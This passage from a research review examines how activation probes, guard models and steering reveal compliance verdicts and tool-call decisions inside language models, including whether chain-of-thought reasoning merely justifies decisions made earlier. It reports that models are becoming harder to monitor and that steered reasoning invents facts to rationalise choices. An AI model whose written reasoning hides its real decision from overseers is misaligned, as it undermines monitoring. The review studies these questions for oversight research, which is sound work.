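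On DynaBench, a set of conversations between users and an assistant, the method reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 86.0% with Qwen2.5-7B but only 66.8% with Mistral-7B. A language model used as a judge reached 70.1%. The best layer depended on the type of policy, with information leaks easiest to detect in earlier layers and transaction violations in middle to late layers. Searching for a single "compliance layer" could therefore miss violations that become readable at other layers.

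In the audit, a word-count classifier scored 0.982 on DynaBench, but it had been trained on part of the test set. When Sadhu and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's separate training set, its F1 score was only 0.51–0.61, so the whitening result can't be dismissed as the same shortcut. In their direct comparison, ICS scored 0.46, about chance. However, they had cut off the conversations at 512 tokens for ICS, so its "final" token often came before the real end, while the whitening method used the full text.

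Whitening detects any departure from the compliant examples, whether or not the departure breaks a rule, so an unfamiliar but permitted request could score high. Rachmil and colleagues reduce this risk by grouping policies into categories and estimating separate statistics for each. This makes the comparison more specific, but two policies in the same category with opposite requirements would still share the same reference vectors.

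### Rules written outside the model

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, avoid asking the activations for a verdict at all. Their detector looks for 23 simpler elements, such as making a threat, discussing tax or telling the user to click on something. A person then writes the rule as a logical formula. The rule for scams that impersonate a tax authority is

$$\text{threaten} \wedge \text{taxation}$$

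where ∧ means "and". Unlike ICS, the system produces a reading for every generated token. It combines attention outputs from several layers and passes them to a small recurrent network, so it is not a linear probe. Attention outputs detected 95.5% of positive examples, compared with 82.3% for feed-forward outputs, a much larger gap than Sadhu and colleagues found for ICS. By default, the rule applies if both elements occur anywhere in the conversation, even at different tokens.

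Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the system on nine kinds of misuse with Mistral-7B. It averaged an AUROC of 0.99 and, in each category, flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations on closely related topics. A classifier trained on each type of misuse as a whole averaged an AUROC of 0.97 but flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing.

These numbers may overstate the system's performance because GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations. The system wrongly flagged 8.8% of ordinary conversations from one existing dataset and 0.8% from another. The main comparison includes commercial moderation tools and other activation monitors but no classifier based on word counts, so it is unclear how much of the task could be solved from vocabulary alone.

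Because the formula is outside the model, editing it changes which conversations the system flags, without retraining. But the formula can only combine elements that the detector recognises. "Retains personal data" could be one of them, though the GDPR example also requires comparing four hundred days with the rule's limit. Either the detector would have to make that comparison, or another program would have to extract the two numbers and compare them.

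## Rule and case together: whether one forward pass judges compliance

On most compliance benchmarks, a detector can score well without comparing the case with the rule, because it can predict the label from the case alone. A better test crosses two rules with two cases, so that each rule and each case appears in one violating pair and one compliant pair. Sadhu and colleagues built such a benchmark, and in one of its examples a bank simplifies its checks on a dormant account with a balance of 2,500 dollars.

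| | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: simplified checks only below 1,000 dollars (retail) or 5,000 dollars (institutional) | Violation | Complies |
| Rule B: the same two limits, swapped | Complies | Violation |

To reach the verdict, a model has to read the account type, look up the limit for that type, and compare that limit with the balance. The rule alone, or the account type alone, leaves each verdict with a 50% chance of being correct.

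### Why adding is not enough

Suppose a detector assigns one number to the rule and another to the case, and adds them:

$$s(\text{rule}, \text{case}) = f(\text{rule}) + g(\text{case})$$

A higher score means a violation is more likely. The last column below uses *f*(A) = 3, *f*(B) = 1, *g*(retail) = 5 and *g*(institutional) = 0.

| Pair | Label | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, retail | Violation | *f*(A) + *g*(retail) | 8 |
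| A, institutional | Complies | *f*(A) + *g*(institutional) | 3 |
| B, retail | Complies | *f*(B) + *g*(retail) | 6 |
| B, institutional | Violation | *f*(B) + *g*(institutional) | 1 |

AUROC compares each violation with each complying pair. Subtracting the two complying scores from the score of the violation in the first row gives *g*(retail) − *g*(institutional) and *f*(A) − *f*(B). For the violation in the last row, the differences are the same two numbers with their signs reversed. So for every comparison in which a violation scores higher, there is another in which a violation scores lower, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever numbers the detector assigns.

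If a vector is the sum of a part that depends on the rule and a part that depends on the case, a linear probe's score is also such a sum. So a linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined the two nonlinearly, for example in a direction that is positive for violations and negative for compliance. Copying both to the last token with fixed attention weights would only add them, so a nonlinear step, such as a feed-forward layer, has to combine them. A probe with a hidden layer is less informative because it can combine the rule and the case itself.

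Over many sets of four, the AUROC of a sum can differ slightly from 0.5, because the scores may be more spread out in some sets than in others. But a sum can never classify all four pairs in a set correctly with one threshold. The scores of the two violations add up to the same total as the scores of the two complying pairs, so the violations can't both be above the threshold while the complying pairs are both below it.

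Some rules can be judged without an interaction between rule and case. For the ninety-day retention rule, days kept minus days allowed gives the right verdict for every case and every limit, and this is a sum of one term from the case and one from the rule. Two cases can't each break a different one of two such limits while meeting the other, because a case that breaks the looser limit also breaks the stricter one. The argument for an interaction applies to rules with categories, exceptions or ranges.

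### The crossed benchmark

The benchmark has 200 templates, 25 in each of eight domains, including the GDPR, health privacy and cryptocurrency regulation. Each template has two rules and two cases, making four rule-case pairs per template and 800 rows in total. The two cases share a number that lies between the rule's two thresholds and differ only in the category that determines which threshold applies. A numeric comparison determines each label, so labeling requires no human judgment. Sadhu and colleagues inspected 45 templates by hand and found cosmetic errors in four but no faults in the design.

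They had first tried a simpler test, with 208 real cases that each appeared once with a permissive rule and once with a prohibitive one, so the kind of rule alone determined the label. Logistic probes trained on these pairs reached an AUROC of 0.874 on Llama-3.2-1B and 0.943 on Llama-3.1-8B. On the crossed benchmark, probes of the same type reached 0.507 and 0.616. The two tests also use different cases, but much of the earlier success probably came from detecting whether a rule was permissive.

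| Detector on the crossed benchmark | AUROC | All four pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 | 0% |
| Original compliance directions, three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Refitted logistic probe, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.507 | 0% |
| Refitted logistic probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.616 | 7.0% |
| Refitted probe with a hidden layer, Qwen3-8B | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Whitening detector | 0.498 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.500 and 0.515 | 0–0.5% |
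| Latent Policy Guard, given the rule | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, one-token answer | 0.507 | 0% |
| Same judge with a chain of thought | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Some of these failures were certain in advance. Word counts are a sum over words, and the two rules in the bank example contain the same words. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are safety classifiers with fixed categories and never receive the rule. The whitening detector used its developers' existing policy categories and was not calibrated on the new rules.

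A detector that only adds a rule term and a case term would score 0% in the last column, so 7.0% for a linear probe suggests that Llama-3.1-8B combines the two to some extent. Sadhu and colleagues instead compare the column with 6.25%, the chance of getting four labels right by flipping a coin, which makes the refitted probes look barely better than guessing. The best result, 0.670, is weaker evidence about the model because the probe's hidden layer may have done some of the combining. An untrained network would be a useful comparison for both results, since random layers also mix their inputs nonlinearly, as they did in the base-digit experiment.

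A judge's score on an ordinary benchmark can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.901 as a judge on OmniCompliance, where the cases give away most labels, but its one-token answers were at chance on the crossed benchmark. When the prompt let it reason step by step, its AUROC on the crossed benchmark rose to 0.849, and it got all four pairs right in about three quarters of the templates.

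The reasoning result comes from a random sample of 40 templates, with one prompt and one seed. The 74.4% matches 29 out of 39, so one template probably produced no usable answer. The 95% confidence interval is wide (58.9–85.4%). Reasoning also gave the model much more computation, since every written token requires another forward pass. Sadhu and colleagues therefore conclude only that the benchmark is solvable, not that reasoning is necessary. To test whether the content of the reasoning matters, the model could generate the same number of meaningless tokens before its answer. The content probably does matter, because once the model has written that the limit for retail accounts is 1,000 dollars, later tokens can attend to that result.

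### No verdict, or a verdict somewhere else

If a model can't give the right answer in one token, its vectors may contain no verdict for a probe to find. In that case, the probe fails on the crossed benchmark because of a limit in the model, and a better probe wouldn't help. That would differ from Schwarz's matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests, where new probes recovered the distinction. New probes trained on the crossed benchmark recovered only a little.

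The verdict could also be present at a token or layer that the probes didn't read. Sadhu and colleagues refitted the probes for Llama-3.2-1B at the layer they chose for the original direction. Their comparison of token positions used OmniCompliance, so it can't show where a verdict on the crossed pairs would be. The probed texts normally end with the case, and a verdict has little use before the prompt includes a question about it. A wrong one-token answer doesn't prove the verdict is absent either, because the model might compute it and fail to use it.

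A few experiments could separate these possibilities:

- Put the same question after every rule and case, and train probes at each layer and at each token from the end of the case to the last prompt token. Use some templates to choose the layer and token, and others for testing. Success at a new place would mean that the earlier probes had read the wrong one. Failure everywhere would suggest that the verdict is absent or stored nonlinearly.
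- Find a model that answers all four pairs correctly in one token. By the final layer, its last prompt token must contain the verdict, because the model predicts the answer from that vector. Researchers could then follow the verdict back through earlier layers and tokens.
- Patch a vector from a violating pair into a run on a complying one. If the donor also concerns a bank account, a changed answer might mean only that the patch carried over the account type or the limit. A donor from an unrelated template, such as one about consent, would be better evidence that the vector carries a verdict.

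### One-pass comparisons in other models

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, ran an experiment of the last kind on a simpler task. They told Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, to answer "yes" only if an item's price was within a given range. The model answered in one token and was right 85% of the time. The correct answer can depend on an interaction between range and price. For example, with ranges of 1–4 and 5–8 dollars and prices of 2 and 6 dollars, the correct answer for each range is "yes" at one price and "no" at the other, and the correct answer for each price is "yes" with one range and "no" with the other.

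The researchers compared several procedures the model might follow. In one, it checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, then combines the two results. To look for a variable that stores one of these results, they trained a rotation of the model's vectors so that a group of the rotated coordinates would carry it. They then replaced those coordinates with the ones from another prompt. Suppose the coordinates carry the result of the lower-bound check. If the first prompt's price is within its range and the second prompt's price is below its lower bound, the swap should change the answer from "yes" to "no".

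At the best tokens and layers, the model's answers after these swaps matched the predictions for the boundary checks as often as, or slightly more often than, the model solved the original task. Two other procedures matched at most about 72% of the time. One compared the price with the midpoint of the range, and the other stored the whole range as a single variable. With a random rotation, the match was about 50% for the boundary checks and 60% for the other two. The rotation has 16.8 million trained numbers, so the search could perhaps find a pattern that the model doesn't normally use, but the same freedom didn't produce as close a match for the other two procedures.

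So a fairly small model can compare a case with a rule in one forward pass. But the price rule has only one range. The bank rule requires the model to select a limit before it can compare. The instruction experiments showed that models can look up the value of a named field without written reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B may therefore be able to do each step and still fail to do them in sequence.

Training can also teach a model to apply rules without generating text. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies Certo, a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned to choose among possible actions. Certo reads the rules, the situation and one candidate action together, then scores the action from the vector at the last token. When the right choice depended on a stated rule, Certo chose correctly every time, both with 5 possible actions and with 17.

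When the model encoded each candidate action separately from the rules and the situation, and the resulting vectors were then compared, its accuracy fell to 54% with 5 candidates and 24% with 17. The rules and the situation were still encoded together, so the drop came from separating the action from them. Training on pairs of situations that differed in one condition, such as whether a deadline had passed, largely reversed the drop on new synthetic rules. After this training, the model answered both situations in a pair correctly 98.7% of the time, up from 30%.

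Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the model follows the rule. Their pairs changed the situation and kept the rule, so the model could have learned to associate "past the deadline" with refusing a request. They have not yet tested pairs that keep the situation and change the rule. On real insurance, policy and contract questions, reading the rule and case together gave the right answer in 31 of 36 easier cases, compared with 18 when they were encoded separately. In 29 harder cases, the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

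Experiments with abstract patterns also suggest that models combine tokens into relations. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used word sequences with patterns such as ABBA, as in "cat dog dog cat". Probes trained on one set of words could identify the same pattern in other words, such as "oil pig pig oil", and worked best in the middle layers. Whether two words match is an interaction, because it depends on both words. But recognising a repeated word is much easier than applying a legal limit, so the result mainly suggests the middle layers as a place to look for a compliance verdict.

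None of these studies tested a large general-purpose model on rules and cases crossed as in the bank example. The largest models in Sadhu and colleagues' crossed tests have 8 billion parameters, so we can't assume that much larger models would also score at chance when they answer in one token.

### A guard that cites the right rule

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) presents Latent Policy Guard, a 4-billion-parameter classifier that receives the policy along with the text to be judged. The researchers designed it because they had found that other guards depend too little on the supplied rules. In their test, they removed only the violated rule from the list, which should change the verdict to "safe". Qwen3-4B switched its verdict in 64% of cases without reasoning and 82% with it. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply custom policies, switched in only 36%.

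LPG is meant to keep much of the benefit of reasoning without having to write it out. Before giving a verdict, it generates ten latent tokens, vectors that it feeds back into itself as if they were words. Four represent the user's intent and six represent the relevant policies. During training, a larger loss keeps the model's internal vectors close to those of a teacher model that reasons in text, and a smaller one makes the latent tokens carry enough information to reconstruct a summary of the teacher's reasoning. LPG then writes a short verdict with the numbers of any violated rules. Li and colleagues gave every training example a different policy list so that the model couldn't rely on memorised rules or their order.

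Each latent token requires an extra forward pass, so LPG uses more computation than a one-pass detector. The extra passes seem to help. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled policies and some violated rules removed, accuracy was 72.2% with ten latent tokens and 68.1% with none. DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8%, only slightly below LPG with ten tokens. LPG's lead was much larger on GuardSet-X, which also supplied training data, at 96.9% to 81.7%.

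Sadhu and colleagues tested LPG on 200 violating pairs from the crossed benchmark. They listed the violated rule with four irrelevant rules from other domains, and LPG flagged 182 of the 200. They then changed the list and checked how many of those 182 verdicts became "safe".

| Change to the policy list | Verdict changes to "safe" |
|---|---|
| Remove the violated rule | 44.5% |
| Replace it with the rule that permits the same case | 7.1% |
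| Add more irrelevant rules | 2.7% |

The replacement is the most specific test. In the bank example, it swaps rule A for rule B but keeps the same retail account, so the correct verdict changes from "violation" to "complies". LPG still flagged about 93% of these cases. Reordering the list left 92.5% of verdicts unchanged, so changing the rule's content had about as little effect as changing its position.

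LPG nevertheless cited the right position in the list 91–95% of the time. But the other rules came from different domains, so LPG could find the only banking rule in a list by topic, without checking the limit. A list of several banking rules with different limits would test whether it can identify the clause that the case breaks.

The two studies are compatible. LPG learned mainly from conversations and safety policies, while the crossed benchmark uses short regulatory cases with numeric limits. LPG also trained on examples with different rules, but these may not have required it to distinguish two nearly identical rules with swapped numbers. Its good results on familiar policies therefore don't carry over to this kind of comparison.

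Sadhu and colleagues also ran LPG on the original DynaBench conversations. Its AUROC was 0.681 with the correct policies, 0.687 with policies for an unrelated case and 0.913 with no policies. They suggest that the policies took up space in LPG's limited input window and pushed out useful parts of the conversation. If so, the differences in AUROC reflect the lost text as well as how LPG uses rules.

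A model can also cite a rule in its written reasoning without applying it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes a test that keeps the facts of a legal case fixed and asks for a verdict under each of two legal authorities. It records separately whether the reasoning names the authority and whether the verdict changes. Cases where the authorities imply different outcomes give the clearest evidence, because in other cases the same verdict may be correct under both.

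### Verdict Without the Rule

*Verdict Without the Rule*, a follow-up by Sadhu and colleagues, tests whether larger models use the rule in ordinary cases. They asked five models for one-word verdicts on up to 200 cases from each of 20 OmniCompliance domains. They then deleted, replaced or negated the rule, as they did when testing the probe. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed.

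| Model | Deleted | Replaced | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.6 | 10.3 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2 | 11.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The low rates confirm that verdicts on this dataset hardly depend on the rule, even in a 70-billion-parameter model. Llama Guard's rates are low simply because it answered "compliant" 98.5% of the time when the researchers put each rule into a slot meant for one of its built-in safety categories.

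The models differ in a way that the total number of changes doesn't show. Deleting the rule turned 187 of Llama-3.3-70B's right verdicts wrong, while the overall rate implies that it turned only about 54 wrong ones right. For Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers are 132 and about 120, so most of its changes could be noise. The larger model does seem to use the rule in some cases, and since it answers in one word, it can't reason in writing first. But the test doesn't show that it combines the rule with the case, because it could be using a cue in the rule alone.

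In the cases where deletion turned a right verdict wrong, replacing the rule changed 73–78% of the general-purpose models' verdicts. Sadhu and colleagues interpret this as the models closely tracking the rule. However, randomly pairing the original and new verdicts from the same cases would produce changes 67–72% of the time. Only Llama-3.1-8B clearly exceeded its random-pairing rate after correction for multiple tests.

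Results from other datasets limit the finding. Averaged over the three kinds of change, Llama-3.3-70B changed 8.1% of its verdicts on OmniCompliance but 31.8% on ContractNLI, where it decides whether a contract supports or contradicts a statement. The statement takes the place of the rule, so deleting it leaves no question to answer and should change more verdicts. On two tasks from LegalBench, the rate was 25.5%, but the model's accuracy was 49.7%, about chance.

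The researchers also tried two fixes. The first was a prompt that supplied the full rule and told the model to quote the most relevant clause before giving its verdict. On the cases where Llama-3.3-70B's verdict had never changed, this prompt didn't significantly improve any model's accuracy, and it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 2.8 points. The second fix, steering two Llama models along the compliance direction, didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

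These tests left little room for improvement, because both Llama models already judged about 92–93% of those cases correctly. When the case alone reveals the verdict, a model can be right without using the rule, so a repair that made it use the rule wouldn't necessarily raise accuracy. The crossed benchmark would be a better test of the same prompt and steering, and of the 70-billion-parameter model's one-token answers, because the case alone doesn't determine the verdict there.

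## Tool calls and answers: decisions readable before written reasoning

On the crossed benchmark of rules and cases, Llama-3.1-8B reached most of the right verdicts only when it could write out its reasoning first. By contrast, a probe could predict most refusals from the vector at the first reasoning token. Developers monitor AI agents partly by reading their chains of thought, so it matters which pattern is more common. If a model has decided before it starts writing, the text may only justify the decision.

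The question is becoming more pressing as models do more without writing anything down. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one of its tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the hardest problems it solved would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest that earlier models solved. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these results, that some of the properties are weakening faster than the team had expected.

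### Whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a reasoning model's choice between calling a tool, such as a weather service, and replying in text. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. When2Call gives the model a request and a list of tools, and a tool call is the right response in about 57% of its examples. In the others, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it can't help. The second benchmark combines two parts of BFCL, one where the tools suit the request and one where they don't.

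The researchers let each model reason and act, then trained logistic probes to predict its action from the residual stream at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning. Before any reasoning, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. AUROC dropped early in the reasoning, about 5% of the way through, and was close to 1 again by the end. The predictions before the reasoning and at the end of it agreed in over 80% of cases.

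Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty that the reasoning introduces. The earlier signal remains available, though, because the causal mask keeps the last prompt token's vector unchanged while the model writes, and later tokens can attend to it. The dip may have more to do with the tokens themselves, since the last prompt token is the same in every example, while the token 5% into the reasoning could be almost any word, and its vector also has to help predict the next one.

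The study has no text baseline, which is a serious gap because a classifier given only the request and the tool list might predict many of the actions. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, so there is nothing to call, and the BFCL examples come from two collections that may differ in wording.

### A tendency or a decision

Even a probe that beats a text baseline may be detecting a tendency rather than a decision. The vector before the reasoning is the same every time the model receives a given prompt, but the sampled reasoning can differ. Suppose a model calls a tool 80% of the time on half of the prompts and 20% of the time on the other half. A probe that tells the two halves apart perfectly has an AUROC of 0.80 at predicting the call. No probe at that position can do better, because in one run out of five the reasoning leads to the less likely action.

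An AUROC above 0.95 means the prompt settles most outcomes more firmly than in this example. But a prompt can settle an outcome before the model has computed it, just as two numbers determine their product before anyone multiplies them. A probe could also predict the outcome from a correlate, such as how closely the request resembles a tool's description. To show that the model has already decided, researchers would need evidence that it has computed the choice and that its later behaviour depends on the result.

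### Steering the tool call

To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the difference of means, *v*, between tool-call and no-call examples just before the reasoning. They added it to the residual stream at one layer, with a strength α:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative α pushes it away. The table shows how many decisions flipped at each strength, with 100 held-out examples for each direction.

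| Model and benchmark | Size of α | Tool call to no call | No call to tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 26%, 49% | 16%, 38%, 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6%, 12%, 26% | 11%, 32%, 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 9%, 11% | 3%, 13%, 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9%, 27%, 58% | 29%, 52%, 79% |

In a control experiment, steering with a true/false direction of similar size, taken from a set of logic problems, flipped no decisions in any model or benchmark, so general disruption doesn't explain the flips. The tool direction may still represent something other than a decision, because a direction that made the available tools seem more suitable would have the same effect.

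The steering strengths are also large. If the researchers used the difference of means without rescaling it, α = 1 would already move the average no-call vector to the average tool-call vector. Steering at α = 4 flipped at most 16% of decisions.

The more important limitation is that they took the direction from the position before the reasoning but added it throughout the prompt and at every generated token, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of steering at that position. When Qwen3-4B's reasoning was turned off, steering at the highest strength on When2Call induced tool calls in 29% of cases, down from 62% with reasoning, and suppressed them in 18%, down from 49%. Much of the effect probably came through the written reasoning, which gave the steering hundreds more tokens to act on.

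Models also seem easier to steer on requests that they reason about at greater length, which suggests that some decisions were less settled than others. When Qwen3-4B was steered toward calling a tool on When2Call, the decisions that flipped had taken an average of 420 reasoning tokens without steering, compared with 158 for those that did not flip. The flipped decisions had the longer average in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, though in one the difference was tiny.

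### Reasons for an induced decision

In one example, a user says "play baby Shark" and the only available tool is `set_volume`. Before the model writes its reasoning, the probe gives a tool call a probability of 0.16. The unsteered model writes that no function can play audio and tells the user so. When steered with α = 12, Qwen3-4B writes about the same mismatch but then justifies using the tool anyway, and sets the volume to 100 even though the request doesn't mention volume.

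Esakkiraja and colleagues used two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify how steering changed the reasoning. Their classifications matched for 58 of the 62 tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of those 58, Qwen3-4B's reasoning included invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. In the other 5, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it.

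Steering away from a tool call more often produced hesitation. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model called the search tool after five sentences. The steered model considered whether the city's name needed a state, wrote 2.87 times as much reasoning and then asked the user for more details.

The researchers describe this as rationalisation, with the model justifying a choice that the steering has already made. But the written reasoning comes before the tool call, and the steering acts on it directly, so the model may make the call because of what it has just written. Also, when no tool fits or a detail is missing, the model can't argue for a call without making something up or ignoring a problem. The judges knew which response was steered and in which direction, which could have influenced their classifications too.

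Written reasoning can leave out an influence on the answer even without steering. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) removed one news article at a time from the prompts of a model trained to forecast events. In 460 cases, this moved the model's stated probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally did between runs.

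### Answers before a chain of thought

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the answers to yes-or-no questions. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 chat models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four tasks: spotting anachronisms, checking logical deductions, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, and judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

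The probe was a difference-of-means direction at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. The researchers randomised which of options A and B meant "yes", so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter. For 50 correctly answered questions per model and task, they also replaced the reasoning with "..." or with misleading reasoning that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

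| Task | Probe AUROC | Accuracy gained from reasoning | Answers changed by "..." | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | −10.4 to 11.8 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgement | 0.993–0.998 | −1.4 to 2.6 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 7.4 to 11.2 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | −0.2 to 24.2 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

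The probes did worst on logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues conclude that models work out those answers while they write. Yet Gemma 2 9B, which gained the most from reasoning on this task among the five models, also had the highest probe score. The smallest models were often wrong even with reasoning, and their answers may have been too erratic to predict.

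The results for individual models also show that how well a probe predicts an answer doesn't always match whether the model has already decided on it. On sport, the probe for Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.956, but 52% of the model's answers changed when "..." replaced its reasoning. The probe could predict the answer well, even though the model often gave a different one without the reasoning. On logical deduction, the probe for Qwen 2.5 3B reached only 0.690, but none of the 50 answers changed. That model could evidently reach those answers without written reasoning, even though the probe could barely decode them at the colon. The "..." may itself have biased some models towards one answer, so neither case is conclusive.

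The results with misleading reasoning are clearer evidence against a fixed decision. On the anachronisms task, the answer was almost perfectly decodable before the reasoning, and the models hardly needed the reasoning to produce it. They still abandoned that answer more than half the time when the misleading reasoning supported a different one.

This study has no text baseline either. In one of its anachronism examples, a soldier speaks into his iPhone at Iwo Jima, and the word "iPhone" alone suggests the answer. A classifier using only word counts might do well on such questions, and perhaps on social judgements, where some actions have obviously negative names.

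### Steering the answer

Cox and colleagues added their probe direction at every token after the prompt and compared it with random directions of the same size at right angles to it. The probe direction flipped more answers than the random ones in every combination of model and task, with the largest advantage in the larger models. An earlier abstract of the work, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reported flips in over 50% of cases. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because a model disrupted into guessing also changes about half of its yes-or-no answers. The random directions leveled off near 50%, so the probe direction's advantage over them is much stronger evidence than the flip rate alone.

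Steered models sometimes invented a premise, such as Lionel Messi playing basketball, and reasoned correctly from it. In other cases they stated true premises and drew the wrong conclusion. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were. The researchers cite cases like this one as evidence that steering can change the answer without changing the argument for it. However, they also steered the tokens that state the answer, which they acknowledge could have changed the answer directly.

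Many of the responses were incoherent. The researchers had a language model classify the reasoning, then rechecked a random sample of 200 classifications. In that sample, the model had labeled 47 responses as having invented premises but valid logic, 40 as having true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 as having both faults.

### Forecasts with the reasoning skipped

Sarfati and colleagues tested more directly what written reasoning adds by giving a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model an empty reasoning block, which forced it to answer at once. On 67% of the test questions, the immediate answer matched the one the model most often gave after reasoning. On two sets of questions from another news source, the match rates were 64% and 56%. The questions are open-ended, with many possible answers, so the agreement is far above chance.

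Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points on the main test set. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and put more probability on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The answer after reasoning differed from the immediate one on about a third of the questions. For most questions, though, the model could already produce its forecast from the prompt, and reasoning mainly raised the probability of that forecast. This is better evidence of an early decision than a probe score, because it comes from the model's own answers.

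The probes in this study instead predicted whether the forecast would be correct. In an 8-billion-parameter model, probes that pooled vectors from several tokens reached an AUROC of about 0.76 by the end of the prompt, and reading later in the reasoning added almost nothing. The prompt may explain much of this, because a probe could predict success by detecting whether the supplied articles contained the answer. The model was right on 86–94% of questions when they did and on only about 26–33% when they didn't. The study mainly compared the probes with the model's stated confidence, which ranked forecasts equally well, rather than with a text classifier.

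Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, also predicted whether a chain of thought would succeed before the model had generated any of it. They did include a text baseline, a BERT classifier, which performed worse than their probe. But it used only the generated tokens, so it doesn't show how well the wording of the question predicts success.

### A decision readable only at the end

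In *Why2Speak* (2026), Mendi and Bent found a very different pattern. In their task, Qwen3-8B follows a conversation between several people and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is appropriate in about 13% of cases, such as when the group has accepted a false claim.

They trained linear probes to predict the model's decision and compared them with a text baseline that used weighted word counts from the conversation.

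| Point in the reasoning | AUROC for the decision |
|---|---|
| Text baseline | 0.631 |
| Before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64–0.68 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.976 |

Through three quarters of the reasoning, the decision was hardly easier to predict from the vectors than from the words of the conversation. These low scores are the important result. The high score at the end is unsurprising, because by then the model has probably written down its conclusion.

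A probe could read information about the situation much earlier. Before the reasoning, it identified which of five kinds of contribution the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition, with a balanced accuracy of 0.506. Chance was 0.20, and probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 0.29. By the end of the reasoning, accuracy had fallen to 0.335. The model seems to encode the kind of situation before it encodes a decision about what to do.

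Mendi and Bent also tested whether the content of the reasoning matters. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions. Replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%, so the first half of the real reasoning helped keep the original decision. Many of the changes came from disrupting the format rather than from missing content, which the researchers might have overlooked without the filler condition.

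In the original setup for the reinforcement learning experiments, the model attempted each prompt eight times, and in about 15 of 16 groups all eight attempts received the same reward. The model had only two actions, and the basic reward depended on whether it chose correctly, so it presumably made the same choice each time. With 16 attempts and more random sampling, all attempts received the same reward in only about 3 of 16 groups. So under some conditions the prompt largely determined the outcome even though a probe could hardly read it in advance, as one would expect if the model reliably works out the decision in writing.

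### What separates the cases

One difference between the studies is whether the model can make the choice without reasoning. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B spoke in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. It therefore had little ability to tell when to speak, which left little for a probe to detect. The models in the other studies could often answer immediately, and a single forward pass is probably enough to check a request against a list of tools.

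Training can change this. Mendi and Bent fine-tuned the same model to give its decision directly, and a probe at the end of the prompt then reached 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text baseline. A high score is expected here, because the decision was the next token the model had to produce. But the fine-tuned model also made better decisions than the original did with reasoning, so the task itself doesn't require written steps.

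A model's decisions can be readable in advance even if it was trained to reason. Esakkiraja and colleagues could accurately predict the tool calls of GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, before it reasoned. But on the four yes-or-no tasks, Cox and colleagues found an AUROC above 0.9 for the same model only on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect on its answers. How well a decision can be predicted evidently depends a great deal on the task, even within one model.

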